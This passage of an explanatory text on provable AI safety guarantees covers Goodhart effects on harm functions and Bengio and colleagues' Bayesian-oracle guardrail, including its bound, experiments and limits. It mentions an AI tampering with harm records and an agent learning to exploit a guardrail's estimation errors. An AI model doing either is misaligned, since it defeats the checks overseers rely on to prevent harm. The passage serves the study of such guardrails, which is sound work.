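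The danger comes from harm that the harm function leaves out, especially when a system optimises against that function. Suppose the function ignores a side effect with harm 5. Policy A has a recorded worst case of 0.5 and causes the side effect with probability 0.01, while policy B has a recorded worst case of 0.2 and causes it with probability 0.3. A system that minimises the recorded worst case picks B, but B's true worst case could be as high as $0.2+1.5=1.7$, compared with 0.55 for A. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues describe this problem as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They suggest that AI could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidates give different results.

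Deploying a system can also make a correct model wrong. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them, and say we should assume that powerful AI will cause such shifts. In the accident example, staff who trust the guarantee might take less care, which could raise the probability of a minor accident to 0.6. The worst-case expected harm would then be $0.6+0.5=1.1$, above the limit. Letting an adversary react to the system's actions covers such changes only if the credal sets already contain the new behaviour.

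### A set of theories chosen by data

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use data to choose the models over which to take the worst case. They consider a countable list of theories, each assigning probabilities to observations and to harm. They assume that one theory on the list is true and that the prior gives it positive probability. They want a guardrail that rejects an action if its probability of harm might exceed a limit.

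Averaging over the posterior, like averaging over a credal set, can give a low probability of harm even when one theory assigns harm a high probability. Suppose one theory has posterior probability 0.9 and assigns harm a probability of 0.01, and another has posterior probability 0.1 and assigns harm a probability of 0.5. The average is 0.059, which is below a limit of 0.1.

For independent and identically distributed observations, Bengio and colleagues pick the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, which in this example is the second theory. They prove that after some finite number of observations, the chosen theory's harm probability is never below the true harm probability, but the theorem doesn't specify that number.

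For other data, they use the fact that the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability is a supermartingale. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the posterior probability of the truth therefore stays at or above $\delta$ times its prior probability for all time, except with probability at most $\delta$. Now pick a number $\alpha$ smaller than $\delta$ times that prior probability. Keep each theory whose posterior probability is at least $\alpha$ times the total for itself and all the theories ranked above it. Since the total is at most one, the true theory stays in the set, and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

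$$\text{true probability of harm}\ \le\ \max_{\text{theories kept}}\ \text{predicted probability of harm}$$

at every time. The right-hand side is the upper expectation over a finite set of distributions, so the final test is the same as before. The difference is that the set depends on the data, and the guarantee that it contains the truth depends on the prior.

In each episode of the experiment, an agent has ten actions and up to 25 steps, and the average reward of each action depends on a hidden string of ten bits. A reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the episode. All 1,024 possible strings are equally likely at the start, so a guarantee with $\delta=0.05$ requires a very small $\alpha$, below about 0.00005.

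Over 10,000 episodes, guardrails with $\alpha$ near 0 rejected almost every action, which kept both deaths and rewards low. With $\alpha$ near 1, they rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed much like the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. In a separate test without a guardrail, the bound overestimated harm more often than the theory guarantees. But for actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5, the bound usually underestimated harm when $\alpha$ was large. The settings that allowed useful work were therefore far outside the guarantee's range.

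The bound also relies on the true theory being on the list. If it isn't, the posterior still concentrates, given independent data, on the listed theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, which measures how well they predict the observations. But a theory can predict ordinary observations well and still be wrong about a rare harm.

Tampering causes a further problem. A signal could mean that harm has occurred, or only that the system has recorded harm. These two theories make the same predictions while the recording works, so data can't distinguish them until it fails, and then the data favour the wrong one. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small enough $\alpha$ very probably keeps both theories until the first failure. If the correct theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can then try to prevent the first instance of tampering.

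Open problems include how to limit excessive caution, how to compute the posterior, and how to find the most pessimistic plausible theory while the system is running. A practical guardrail would estimate the posterior and that theory with a neural network, whose errors could make an action look safer than it is. The agent that proposes the actions might also learn to exploit those errors.
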